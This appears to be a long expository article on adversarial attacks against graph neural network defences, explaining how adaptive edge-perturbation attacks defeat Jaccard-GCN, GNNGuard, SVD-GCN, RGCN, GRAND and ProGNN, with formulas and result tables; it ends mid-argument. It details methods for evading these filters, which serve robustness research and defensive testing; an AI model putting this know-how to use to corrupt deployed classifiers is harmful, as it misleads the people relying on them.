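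Under adaptive attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN. SVD-GCN was affected most, and changing 2% of the edges, or about 100 edges in a graph the size of Cora ML, cut its accuracy to below 24%. For comparison, guessing at random among seven topics would get about 14% right, and the MLP in Hou and colleagues' tests got 65%.

A defence that helped on one of the two citation networks did not necessarily help on the other, even though both contain scientific papers described by their words. A good result on a single graph is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust.

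Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in graph neural network defences. A trade-off would have been unsurprising, since image classifiers trained to resist attacks usually lose some accuracy on clean images.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) proved that a model can have both the best possible accuracy and the best possible robustness when it classifies a node newly added to a graph. The result depends on their definition of robustness. Under this definition, a model fails on a changed graph if its prediction changes although the node's most probable class has not, or if its prediction stays the same although the most probable class has changed. A model that always picks the most probable class makes the fewest errors on clean data, and it is also perfectly robust by this definition because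 its prediction changes exactly when the most probable class does. The theorem does not show that training will find such a model.

### A second set of adaptive tests

Hou and colleagues later attacked six of the seven defences again on Cora ML, leaving out SVD-GCN. The first two columns below show the accuracies they measured under global attack, in per cent. The other two show the scores defined above, calculated from their measurements with linear interpolation between the budgets they tested. The global score covers budgets up to 10% of edges, and the local score covers budgets up to 200% of the target's degree.

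| Model | No attack | 5% of edges changed | Global RAUC | Local AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 0 | 73 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 75.3 | 32 | 12 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7 | 73.9 | 28 | 15 |
| GNNGuard | 83.1 | 74.6 | 30 | 21 |
| RGCN | 85.7 | 75.0 | 32 | 15 |
| GRAND | 86.1 | 76.2 | 35 | 16 |
| ProGNN | 85.6 | 76.5 | 35 | 15 |
| SoftMedian | 85.0 | 78.6 | 41 | 40 |

At a budget of 5%, three of the six defences are slightly less accurate than the GCN and two are about a point better. Only SoftMedian leads by more than three points. Against local attacks, every defence scores higher than the GCN, but except for SoftMedian and perhaps GNNGuard, the differences are small compared with the spread between data splits, which is often ten points or more. The MLP beats all of them by a wide margin.

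The table also fits the finding about trade-offs. SoftMedian is the most robust of the six and matches the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph, while GNNGuard has the lowest clean accuracy of any GNN here and gains almost no robustness to global attacks.

These tests are not fully independent of the 2022 study. Hou and colleagues followed its set-up closely and used PGD because it had usually been the strongest attack in that study. They were also proposing their own defence, and weak competitors made it look better. Still, a different group attacked the same models and got much the same results.

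### How far the conclusion reaches

The adaptive attacks give only upper bounds on the defences' robustness, so Mujkanovic and colleagues treat their figures as optimistic estimates. A stronger attack would lower the adaptive scores further and widen the gap to the transfer results, so this limitation does not weaken the main claim.

The claim that some defences are worse than a GCN is less certain, because it compares one upper bound on robustness with another. If the attacks on the GCN were further from the worst case than the attacks on a defence, the order could reverse. That seems unlikely for most defences, since researchers have spent years refining attacks on the GCN and its gradients are easy to follow. The same caution applies to the defences that came out ahead. SoftMedian's lead, for example, could partly reflect the difficulty of attacking it.

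Retuning could have tilted the comparison either way. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues compared models with fixed settings to models tuned for accuracy on validation nodes. On Cora and Citeseer, the tuned models were generally easier to attack. For one combination of attack and model, the share of misclassified targets differed by about 15 percentage points on average. On PubMed, a larger citation network, tuning sometimes made the model harder to attack. Effects of that size could easily exceed the differences between most of the defences in the table above. Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned both sides, which removes the most obvious bias, although an untried setting might still have made a particular defence more robust.

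A more serious limitation is that nodes in Cora ML and Citeseer have only about four neighbours on average, and an attack can easily cause a node with few neighbours to be misclassified. When Ngo and colleagues attacked undefended models on three citation networks, the misclassification rates for the nodes with the most neighbours were only between 5% and 28%. They conclude that tests that ignore the number of neighbours overstate how fragile GNNs are, particularly for real networks in which nodes have many more neighbours.

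Mujkanovic and colleagues used small graphs because most of the defences could not run on much larger ones. Attacks are also hard to run at scale. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, Ngo and colleagues could finish only three of their seven attacks within 120 hours. The strongest of the three made a GCN misclassify 37% of the targets by changing one edge per target, so a large graph does not in itself protect a model. It remains unclear how the seven defences would compare on a dense graph.

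The usual attack budgets may also be too large. An attack on an image is supposed to leave its correct label unchanged, which a person can check by looking at the image. Nobody can check a graph that way. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated artificial graphs using known rules for how each class produces features and edges, so they could calculate a node's most probable class after any change. For most nodes, the usual budgets allowed many changes that made a different class more probable. Every GNN they tested sometimes kept its original prediction after such changes, which they call over-robustness. A conventional test counts this as robustness, even though the prediction should have changed.

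Gosch and colleagues, in their work on adversarial training, make a related criticism of global budgets, which limit the total number of changes but not the number at any one node. By their count, a 5% budget on their version of Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six neighbours. An attacker can therefore completely rewire many nodes without exceeding the limit.

This objection weakens the results at the largest local budgets, where the attacker can replace a target's whole neighbourhood. Accuracy there partly measures how much a model ignores its input. But a forged citation doesn't change what a paper is about, and the MLP can often classify a paper from its words alone. The objection is stronger where links help to define the class, as with membership of a social group. It does little to explain why SVD-GCN's accuracy collapsed when the attacker changed 2%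 of the edges, since the other models kept most of their accuracy under the same budget.

### Tests since 2022

Many researchers now cite the study, but the old way of testing persists. *RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds generated structure to a graph before a model trains on it. In its main experiments, the attacker alters the graph first and the defence is applied afterwards, a protocol the paper calls widely adopted. An appendix reverses the order, so the attacker changes the final, augmented graph. With a quarter of the edges changed, the method still did significantly better than the defence it builds on. The appendix limits this conclusion to the attacks and budget it tested.

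The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues excluded attacks designed around a specific defence, because they argued that real attackers and defenders rarely know each other's methods. GNNGuard performed best of the defences on the homophilous graphs. On Cora, the one-edge attacks that fooled a GCN on 26% to 32% of targets fooled GNNGuard on only 7% to 8%. They also ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and saw only marginal differences, but a standard gradient attack may be weak when it isn't adapted to the defence.

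In adaptive tests by Hou and colleagues, GNNGuard's accuracy on the target nodes fell from 82.7% to 44.0%, compared with 40.7% for the GCN. The attack budget was a fifth of the target's degree, or roughly one edge for a typical paper. GNNGuard's advantage over the GCN was about four to one in the earlier tests, but only three percentage points in these. The two groups of researchers chose their target nodes differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

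*GPromptShield* (2026) offers a general explanation for such reversals. Most defences rely on some property that distinguishes an attacker's edges from genuine ones, and an attacker who knows the property can choose edges that resemble genuine ones in that respect. GNNGuard relies on node similarity. It gives the least weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, which are the edges that attacks computed on an undefended GCN tend to add.

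## Defences that filter out suspicious edges

Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN each use a filter based on some property of the edges that known attacks had added. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that defence designers often studied the edges added by a single attack, such as Nettack.

### The argument from traces

The reasoning behind these defences has three steps:

1. Known attacks leave a trace. Their edges have some measurable property in common, such as joining two papers with no words in common.
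2. The trace separates bad edges from good ones, because few genuine edges have the same property.
3. Removing every edge with the trace therefore removes the threat.

There is good evidence that known attacks leave traces. The 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still describes attacks as concentrating on edges between dissimilar nodes. It is less clear that dissimilarity separates attack edges from genuine ones. If papers on different topics always had dissimilar words, an MLP could classify nearly all of them from their words alone, but it classifies far fewer correctly.

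Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The attacks in the first premise targeted an undefended model, so the attacker had no reason to avoid the trace. The designer would have to show that every damaging set of edges within the budget has the trace, which they can't do by observing past attacks. An attacker who knows the filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it.

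A filter therefore helps only as far as the best attack using permitted edges is weaker than the best attack overall. In the earlier worked example, the attacker flipped a prediction by linking a theory paper to two neural network papers with scores of −3. Suppose a filter blocks those papers but allows others with scores of −2, because they share some vocabulary with the target. Two such edges leave the target's result at 0.05, which still means "theory". A third lowers it to −0.30, so the attacker needs three edges instead of two.

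### Jaccard-GCN

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, proposed the simplest of these filters. They noticed that attacks mostly added edges and tended to connect the target to nodes with different features and labels. In one case, Nettack targeted a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours. It removed the target's edge to a paper that shared some of its words and added edges to two papers that shared none.

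They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity. If $F_u$ is the set of words that occur in paper $u$, then

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|F_u \cap F_v|}{|F_u \cup F_v|},$$

which is the number of words the two papers share divided by the number of different words in both together.

Wu and colleagues first tried letting the model learn a weight for each edge. They chose a paper that a GCN had classified correctly with high confidence and attacked it with Nettack. The GCN then misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. With learned edge weights, the model classified the paper correctly again, with a confidence of 0.912. It had given low weights to most of the edges with little overlap. Wu and colleagues concluded that a fixed rule, deleting every edge with $J_{uv}=0$ before training, could do the same job with less computation.

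The rule barely changed accuracy on clean graphs, and it worked well against the attacks Wu and colleagues tried. Four attacks left a GCN with at most 2.5% accuracy on 40 target nodes in Cora-ML. With the filter, accuracy was between 60% and 77.5%. Wu and colleagues took this as evidence that all the attacks select similar edges and that the defence was to some degree "attack-independent". But all four attacks were designed to fool a GCN without a filter, so they would be expected to select similar edges.

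Later tests with non-adaptive attacks also made the filter look strong. In the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), Metattack changed a quarter of the edges in one graph and reduced a GCN's accuracy to 38.4%, while Jaccard-GCN reached 64.6%.

Attacks need little or no change to get past the filter. The features are fixed, so the attacker can work out in advance which new edges the filter would delete. Mujkanovic and colleagues made Nettack and Greedy Brute Force skip those edges. Gradient attacks needed no change, because a deleted edge has no effect on the model, so its gradient is zero. One shared word between two papers is enough for the edge between them to survive. If each paper contains 20 of the vocabulary's words and they share one, their similarity is only $1/39\approx 0.03$.

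The surviving edges were just as likely to join different classes as edges from attacks on an undefended GCN. The filter changed which papers the attacker linked but did not force the attacker to link papers on the same topic. This fits Jaccard-GCN's poor results in Hou and colleagues' adaptive tests.

A stricter threshold would block more of the attacker's edges, but also more genuine ones. In the Nettack example above, the genuine neighbour that Wu and colleagues described as similar to the target had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.113. *PEANUT* (2026) tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 against a new attack on the Cora citation network. The higher threshold stopped more of the attack but lowered accuracy on the clean graph, because the filter also deleted many original edges.

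Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested the idea on arXiv, a much larger citation network with about 169,000 papers. Its features are continuous, so they replaced the Jaccard similarity with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and called the result Cosine-GCN. It withstood a non-adaptive attack somewhat better than a GCN. It lost that advantage and did slightly worse than the GCN when they attacked it directly with PR-BCD, the block-by-block version of PGD, searching a million candidate edges at a time. They ran this experiment with only one random seed, so the small gap between the two models under PR-BCD means little.

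### GNNGuard

Jaccard-GCN filters the graph once, before training. GNNGuard (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) has the same purpose but reweights the edges in every layer of the model.

Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the designers' code, which differs in places from the formulas in the paper. In each layer, the model first computes the cosine similarity between the current vectors of linked nodes and discards edges below 0.1:

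$$C_{uv} = \frac{h_u\cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}, \qquad S_{uv} = \begin{cases} C_{uv} & \text{if } u \text{ and } v \text{ are linked and } C_{uv}\ge 0.1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It then divides each remaining similarity by the node's total, so that a node's edges have shares that add up to 1, and applies the exponential function to each share:

$$\Gamma_{uv} = \frac{S_{uv}}{\sum_w S_{uw}}, \qquad \hat{\Gamma}_{uv} = e^{\Gamma_{uv}} \ \text{ where } \Gamma_{uv}>0.$$

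Finally, it blends these weights with the previous layer's, so that the graph does not change abruptly between layers, and applies the usual GCN scaling.

The exponential makes the reweighting much milder, because it turns shares between 0 and 1 into weights between 1 and about 2.72. Suppose a paper has three genuine neighbours with a similarity of 0.4 and an attacker adds one with a similarity of 0.1. The shares are 0.31 for each genuine neighbour and 0.08 for the new one, which gives weights of 1.36 and 1.08. The new neighbour is a quarter as similar but gets 79% of the weight of a genuine one. In this version of the defence, most of the protection has to come from the cut-off at 0.1.

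Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard against Nettack and Metattack, neither of which takes the defence into account. On Cora, Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on its targets from 82.6% to 25.0%, and GNNGuard raised it to 70.5%. Jaccard-GCN reached 52.5% and SVD-GCN 47.5%. When Metattack changed a quarter of all edges, GNNGuard reached 72.9% compared with 53.1% for the GCN, but when it changed 5%, GNNGuard's advantage was only half a percentage point.

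The GNNGuard paper also describes an attack on the classification of a paper about internet technology, which had four citations. Nettack added four false citations linking it to very dissimilar papers on artificial intelligence, and an undefended model then misclassified it as an artificial intelligence paper. With GNNGuard, the model classified it correctly.

To attack GNNGuard with gradients, Mujkanovic and colleagues had to increase a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero, and place the cut-off so that it did not block the gradients of discarded edges. The resulting attacks linked nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past the cosine weighting.

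The attacks also deleted more edges than attacks on most other models did. A defence that only filters out suspicious edges cannot restore a genuine edge that the attacker has deleted, because that edge is no longer in the graph to inspect. Deleting a useful edge also makes the target depend more on its remaining neighbours, including any that the attacker has added.

### SVD-GCN

SVD-GCN looks for a trace in the adjacency matrix as a whole and makes no use of similarity between nodes. Since the matrix is symmetric, it is a sum of simple patterns:

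$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k\, v_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes. Each eigenvector $v_k$ has length 1 and contains one number per node. The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ can be positive or negative, and its absolute value $\sigma_k=|\lambda_k|$ is the singular value, which measures how much the pattern contributes. Patterns with large singular values describe the broad structure of the graph, and those with small ones describe details. Researchers call the details "high-rank" or "high-frequency", by analogy with fine detail in images.

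The defence keeps the $r$ patterns with the largest singular values and discards the rest. The GCN then uses this low-rank approximation, written $L_r(A)$ below, instead of the original graph.

In 2020, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues proposed low-rank approximation as a defence in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, because Nettack's changes appeared mainly in patterns with small singular values. Nettack made $d+2$ changes around a target with $d$ neighbours, and the matrix of these changes has a largest singular value of $\sqrt{d+2}$, which is about 2.4 for a target with four neighbours. They argued that the approximation will discard the attack if every singular value it keeps is larger than this.

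Keeping only ten patterns worked best in the tests. After Nettack, an ordinary GCN correctly classified 2% of the targets in Citeseer and 1% in Cora-ML. The defence raised these figures to 64% and 59%. On clean graphs, it lowered the share of correctly classified targets from 83% to 80% in Citeseer and from 82% to 76% in Cora-ML.

#### The designers' own adaptive test

Entezari and colleagues also tested an attack that affects the large patterns, which they called LowBlow. They took the matrix of Nettack's changes, replaced some of its most significant patterns with those of the clean graph, and added the result to the clean adjacency matrix. LowBlow cut the defended GCN's accuracy on the targets to 31% in Citeseer and 35% in Cora-ML, about half the GCN's accuracy against Nettack.

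They did not see this as a serious threat, because LowBlow noticeably changed the degree distribution. When they allowed only changes that preserved this distribution, the attack again affected mainly the small patterns, and they concluded that their defence would stop any unnoticeable attack. But they had tested only one modified attack under this constraint, and other attacks might satisfy it and still get through.

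LowBlow was also unusual in that it produced a matrix of fractional changes spread across the whole graph, instead of adding and removing a limited number of edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that it far exceeded the usual budget and still did less damage than their own attack, which stayed within that budget.

#### Which edges pass the low-rank filter

To attack SVD-GCN within the budget, Mujkanovic and colleagues needed to know how much of a new edge would survive the approximation. Calculating this exactly for each candidate is slow, and gradients through the decomposition are unstable. They therefore derived a simple estimate from the clean graph:

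1. Adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ adds 1 to entry $j$ of row $i$. As a vector, this change is $e_j$, which has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere.
2. The approximation keeps roughly the part of this change that the first $r$ eigenvectors can represent. The matrix $P=\sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^{\top}$ extracts this part, which is $Pe_j$.
3. The amount left in position $j$ is $P_{jj}=\sum_{k=1}^{r} (v_k)_j^2$, the sum of the squared values that the kept eigenvectors have at node $j$.
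4. The edge also changes row $j$ at position $i$, so the estimate averages the two:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}.$$

If $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, the attack uses

$$L_r(A+\delta A) \approx L_r(A) + \delta A\circ W.$$

This assumes that a few new edges barely change the directions of the main eigenvectors, which was true in their experiments.

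The filter blocks most possible edges by giving them very small weights. Each eigenvector has length 1, so its squared values add up to 1, and the $P_{jj}$ values add up to $r$, the number of eigenvectors kept. Mujkanovic and colleagues kept 50 for Cora ML, which has 2,485 nodes, so the average $P_{jj}$ is only about 0.02. A few nodes, however, have values far above this average.

A small graph illustrates which nodes these are. It has a large hub linked to nine other nodes, a small hub linked to four, and two separate pairs of linked nodes. Its singular values are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, followed by zeros. Keeping the first four patterns preserves both hubs and their edges perfectly and deletes the two pairs. The value of $P_{jj}$ is 1 for each hub, $1/9$ for each neighbour of the large hub, $1/4$ for each neighbour of the small one, and 0 for the nodes in the pairs. The table compares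 the estimated weight of a new edge with its actual strength after the approximation, where 1 means that it survives in full:

| New edge | Estimated weight $W_{ij}$ | Actual strength |
|---|---|---|
| Large hub to small hub | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large hub to a node in a pair | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Neighbour of the large hub to neighbour of the small hub | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Neighbour of the large hub to a node in a pair | 0.06 | 0.16 |
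| Node in one pair to node in the other | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimate is too low for several of these edges, but it correctly identifies the ones the filter removes, which is enough to guide the search.

The edge between the hubs survives the approximation in full, although by the designers' argument about singular values it should be discarded. On its own, the edge has a singular value of 1, and the smallest that the defence keeps is 2. The argument fails because a change's survival depends on whether the kept patterns can represent it, not only on its size.

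New edges at high-degree nodes pass the filter because those nodes' rows contain many ones. An approximation that left out such a row would have a large error, so the main patterns have to describe the row closely. Those patterns can then also represent a new edge at the same node.

Mujkanovic and colleagues used the edge weights in several attacks. For Nettack, they added $\log W_{ij}$ to the score of each candidate edge, which heavily penalises edges that the filter would remove. They made Greedy Brute Force skip edges with a weight below 0.2. FGA, which needs only one gradient computation, was weak against every defence except SVD-GCN.

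Even attacks not designed for SVD-GCN can leave it less accurate than an undefended GCN. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) tested both models on a network of political blogs. Under Metattack, SVD-GCN reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for the GCN. Under MinMax, another standard attack, SVD-GCN reached only 62.5%, compared with 70.1% for the GCN. Testing only Metattack would have shown a large improvement and missed the lower accuracy under MinMax.

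### What the successful edges looked like

Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the edges that their strongest attacks changed on each model:

| Property | Jaccard-GCN | GNNGuard | SVD-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of the nodes | Mostly below average in global attacks | Mostly below average in global attacks | Very high |
| Share joining the same class | Same as in attacks on a GCN | Higher | Higher |
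| Feature similarity | Some overlap | Very high | As low as in attacks on a GCN, or lower |
| Deletions | A minority of changes | A larger minority | A minority of changes |

Attacks on every model mostly added edges, though deletions mattered more in local attacks than in global ones. The successful attacks otherwise had little in common. A filter based on feature similarity would miss many of the edges that defeated GNNGuard, but would more easily catch those that defeated SVD-GCN, which often joined dissimilar nodes. Combining the two defences would rule out more edges, but an attacker could then search among the edges that pass both.

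The attacks also cast doubt on the belief that adversarial edges are high-frequency noise. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared each graph's singular values before and after global attacks that changed 7.5% of the edges. As expected, the attacks on SVD-GCN changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than the attacks on a GCN did, since only changes to the main patterns get through SVD-GCN's filter. But some effective attacks on the undefended GCN also changed the large singular values. High-frequency changes were therefore a feature of particular attacks, such as Nettack, and an attacker does not need them even when there is no filter to avoid.

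Changes to the main patterns are more conspicuous, but Mujkanovic and colleagues doubt that a defender could detect them in practice, because the defender has no clean graph for comparison and does not know what its singular values should be.

### What filtering does achieve

Filters do restrict attackers. Successful attacks on GNNGuard and SVD-GCN used edges between nodes of the same class more often than successful attacks on a GCN did, which suggests that these defences blocked some of the cross-class edges that attackers would otherwise have used.

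An attacker who does not know about the filter can waste most of the allowed changes on edges that it removes. In Ngo and colleagues' one-edge attacks on Citeseer, six optimised attacks made a GCN misclassify between 23% and 35% of its targets, but GNNGuard only 3% to 5%. A simple baseline, which chose edges by degree and features without gradients or a substitute model, fooled the GCN on only 15% of targets. Against GNNGuard it matched the best optimised attack at just under 5%, so optimising edges for the wrong model had gained almost nothing.

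Hiding the trace can also weaken an attack, most clearly in injection attacks, where the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proposed an attack objective that rewards damage but penalises links that make neighbours less similar than they are in the original graph. The injected nodes can then get past defences that filter by similarity. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) found this objective less effective when features are discrete, as with lists of words. Its own method kept similarity close to the original for both discrete and continuous features, but it reported that doing this while also performing well against undefended models remained difficult. An attacker who does not know whether a filter is present therefore has to compromise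 between evading a filter and damaging an undefended model.

More recent work tries to learn the filter from data. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) criticise Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN for relying on fixed rules that leave them vulnerable to carefully designed attacks. They train a separate model, the purifier, to reconstruct a clean graph from one with random changes. The purifier then corrects an attacked graph in several small steps before an ordinary GNN classifies the nodes. A learned filter has no single threshold for an attacker to stay above, but it still keeps some edges and removes others. Random changes rarely include the most damaging ones, so a convincing test has to search for edges that both get past the purifier and mislead the classifier.

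## Blocked gradients and memorised graphs

An attack can fail even when the model is not robust, for two reasons. The search may have missed edges that would have changed the predictions, often because part of the defence blocks or distorts the gradients. A stronger attack can find these edges. The model may also have memorised the clean graph, so that edge changes cannot affect it there, even though it would be vulnerable on nodes it has never seen. No attack on the memorised graph can expose this memorisation.

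### Two kinds of zero gradient

Many defences delete edges that score below a hard threshold, and a deleted edge has a gradient of zero. In Jaccard-GCN, that gradient is accurate because the filter depends only on the papers' words and will delete the edge whatever else the attacker changes.

A zero gradient is misleading if the threshold depends on other edges. Suppose a defence deletes every edge whose two endpoints have no neighbour in common. In the earlier worked example, an attacker linked a theory paper to two neural network papers, which lowered its result from 1 to −0.32 and flipped the prediction. Assume that these two papers already cite each other and that all the original edges pass the filter:

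| Edges added | Edges that survive the filter | Target's result |
|---|---|---|
| Target to first paper | None | 1 |
| Target to second paper | None | 1 |
| Both | Both | −0.32 |

Each of the two new edges supplies the common neighbour that the other needs to pass the filter. On the clean graph, both edges have a gradient of zero, so a gradient-based attack misses them. Greedy Brute Force also misses them, because it tests one flip at a time and neither flip has any effect alone. The attacker can find the pair by testing combinations, or by leaving the filter out of the search, which restores the gradients of an undefended model.

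A tester can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the attacker can change the values the threshold depends on. GNNGuard applies its cut-off to comparisons of fixed features in the first layer. In later layers it compares vectors that already contain information from neighbours, so an edge below the cut-off may pass after other edges change. This is a good reason to keep gradients for such edges, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did in their attack.

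### Edges that interact

Even without a filter, a gradient attack can miss edges that help it only in combination. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found many pairs of edges that lowered the attack loss when flipped separately but raised it when flipped together. A gradient describes the effect of each edge on its own, so a gradient attack has no direct way to find such pairs.

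Their attack, EvA, is an evolutionary search that uses no gradients:

1. Start with many random candidates, each a list of edges to flip within the budget.
2. Run the model on each altered graph and measure its accuracy.
3. Keep the most damaging lists, splice parts of them together into new lists, and replace a few edges at random.
4. Repeat from the second step for many generations.

Every candidate is a complete set of edges, so the search measures their combined effect directly. On average, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked single nodes in Cora ML, allowing up to ten changes each. The gradient attack PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes, and EvA failed on two. PR-BCD did better with a budget of one edge, but EvA did better from two edges upwards, as would be expected if PR-BCD was missing interactions between edges.

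An attack that avoids gradients can still be weak. With 5% of the edges changed, a basic version of the evolutionary search left a model with 78.9% accuracy. A version that ranked candidates by accuracy itself lowered this to 54.0%.

EvA also beat PR-BCD on undefended GCNs, whose gradients are easy to compute, so a tester who fixes every blocked gradient in a defence may still miss damaging edges.

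### RGCN and exploding gradients

RGCN gives each node a mean and a variance for every feature. In each layer, it multiplies a feature by a factor that shrinks as the variance grows, so uncertain features count for less. After the last layer, it draws the class scores at random:

$$z = \mu + r\sqrt{v+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean, $v$ the variance and $r$ a random number from a standard normal distribution. The constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$ by default.

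For evasion, Mujkanovic and colleagues needed only a standard gradient attack. Poisoning was harder because the attacker has to differentiate through every training step, and the derivative of the square root is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{v+\epsilon}}.$$

RGCN replaces negative variances with zero, so $v$ can be exactly zero, where the derivative is 5,000. A few factors of that size can dominate the meta-gradient, so the attacker learns little from it about which edges matter.

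The only change needed was to raise $\epsilon$ to $10^{-2}$ during the search, which reduces the derivative at zero variance from 5,000 to 5. A tester who had left $\epsilon$ unchanged could easily have mistaken a numerical problem for robustness.

### GRAND and randomness

GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the data. For each copy, it erases all the features of about half the nodes, averages what remains over neighbourhoods of several sizes, and feeds the result to an MLP. The training loss penalises differences in predictions between copies. GRAND therefore learns not to depend on any particular neighbour.

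After training, GRAND scales features down instead of randomly erasing them, so its predictions are no longer random. The randomness therefore mainly obstructs poisoning. Each time the attacker retrains the model to test a set of edges, GRAND erases the features of different nodes, so the attacker cannot tell whether a slight rise in the attack loss came from the new edges or the new random choices.

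Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same random seed in every iteration of the attack, so GRAND made the same random choices each time and changes in the loss came from changes to the edges. Athalye and colleagues had averaged over random choices in their attacks on image defences, but averaging takes much more computation here because every sample requires another training run. To save memory, the attack also used one altered copy per training round, whereas the tuned defence for Cora ML used four.

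Even then, Meta-PGD found only weak attacks, probably because it got stuck in a local optimum. It found stronger attacks when it started from edges that had damaged ProGNN. Starting from edges that had damaged a GCN was not enough, which surprised Mujkanovic and colleagues.

### ProGNN and the training seed

ProGNN treats the graph as something to learn. It starts from the given adjacency matrix and trains a GCN on a copy, $S$, whose entries can take any value between 0 and 1. At regular intervals during training, it updates $S$:

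1. Adjust $S$ to reduce the training loss, while penalising differences from the original graph and edges between nodes with dissimilar features.
2. Subtract a fixed amount from every singular value and set negative results to zero, which leaves fewer patterns in the graph.
3. Shrink every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, which removes weak edges.
4. Set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

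The second step comes from a penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. This step requires a full decomposition of the matrix each time, so ProGNN is very slow to train.

Mujkanovic and colleagues first attacked a trained ProGNN with PGD and used the resulting edges for poisoning. The edges did damage only if the new model trained with the same random seed as the one they had attacked. A defender would normally use a different seed, so ProGNN would have looked robust. Breaking it took several changes:

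| Obstacle | Solution during the search |
|---|---|
| The edges worked for only one training seed | Train several auxiliary models with different seeds and pick one at random for each PGD step |
| Auxiliary models took too long to train | Leave out the nuclear norm penalty |
| The penalty was not differentiable, which blocked the meta-gradient | Leave it out there too |
| PGD sometimes found no damaging edges | Restart from random points |
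| Meta-PGD soon stopped improving | Start from edges that Meta-PGD had found on a GCN |

The auxiliary models greatly reduced the dependence on the seed, and leaving out the penalty did not weaken the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues report needing all of these changes together.

The researchers modified the defences only for the search. For the final score, they always tested the original defence on the altered graph: ProGNN with its penalty, RGCN with its original constant, and GRAND with all its random copies.

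### Checking the search

Blocked gradients are also a problem in newer models. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents adaptive attacks for five graph transformers, models in which each node can use information from every other node, linked or not. These models often receive information about edges through separate inputs, such as a node's degree. Graphormer, for example, has one learned vector for each whole-number degree. A gradient attack with fractional edges may give a node a degree of 3.4, for which Graphormer has no vector.

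Foth and colleagues filled the gap by mixing 60% of the vector for degree 3 with 40% of the vector for degree 4. Substitutes like this let the attacker move smoothly between real graphs. Foth and colleagues required each one to give exactly the same output as the intact model on any graph with whole edges.

On a dataset of online discussion threads, these attacks did far more damage than a random search with the same number of model runs. The exception was SAN, a transformer that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph. Edges transferred from a GCN damaged SAN more than the adaptive attack did, so the adaptive attack must have missed damaging edges within the same budget. Foth and colleagues suspect that their approximation of the eigenvectors added noise to the gradients or made the search harder.

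A tester can check an adaptive attack on any defence by comparing it with edge changes borrowed from attacks on other models and with a gradient-free search. In 15 of 16 comparisons by Mujkanovic and colleagues, the most damaging global attack on a model was the one designed for it. If either alternative does more damage, the adaptive attack needs more work. If neither does, the attack may still be weak, because all the searches may have missed the same edges.

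### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by attacking it throughout training. In the notation used earlier, it tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{A':\ \lVert A'-A\rVert_0\le 2\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X),\,y\big).$$

The attacker's inner problem is to find the edge changes that most increase the loss under the current weights, and the defender's outer problem is to choose the weights that minimise this worst-case loss. Neither can be solved exactly for a realistic graph, so in each training round the defender runs a short attack on the current model, updates the weights on the altered graph, and then starts the next attack from the clean graph. Gosch and colleagues used 20 attack steps per round after ten rounds of ordinary training.

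Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have lasted in image classification, but Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out of their study, partly because it does not suit poisoning. It needs a clean graph, which a defender facing poisoning does not have, and training around the altered graph might even reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to differentiate through many smaller attacks, which takes a great deal of computation. The reported gains also seemed to come from an additional technique, self-training.

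Self-training uses a first model to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes. A second model then trains on these guesses, called pseudo-labels, together with the true labels. In transductive learning, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes, so the first model guesses the test nodes' labels from the clean graph and the second model trains on those guesses.

### Perfect robustness by memorisation

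Gosch and colleagues proved that transductive tests of evasion have a trivial solution. Take any trained model $f$ and store the clean graph $A$ with it. Whenever someone presents an altered graph $A'$, discard it and use the stored one:

$$\tilde f(A',X) = f(A,X).$$

Let $E(f)$ be the share of test nodes that $f$ misclassifies on the clean graph, and $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ the share it misclassifies after the worst change within the budget. The new model never uses the altered edges, so

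$$E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f) = E(\tilde f) = E(f).$$

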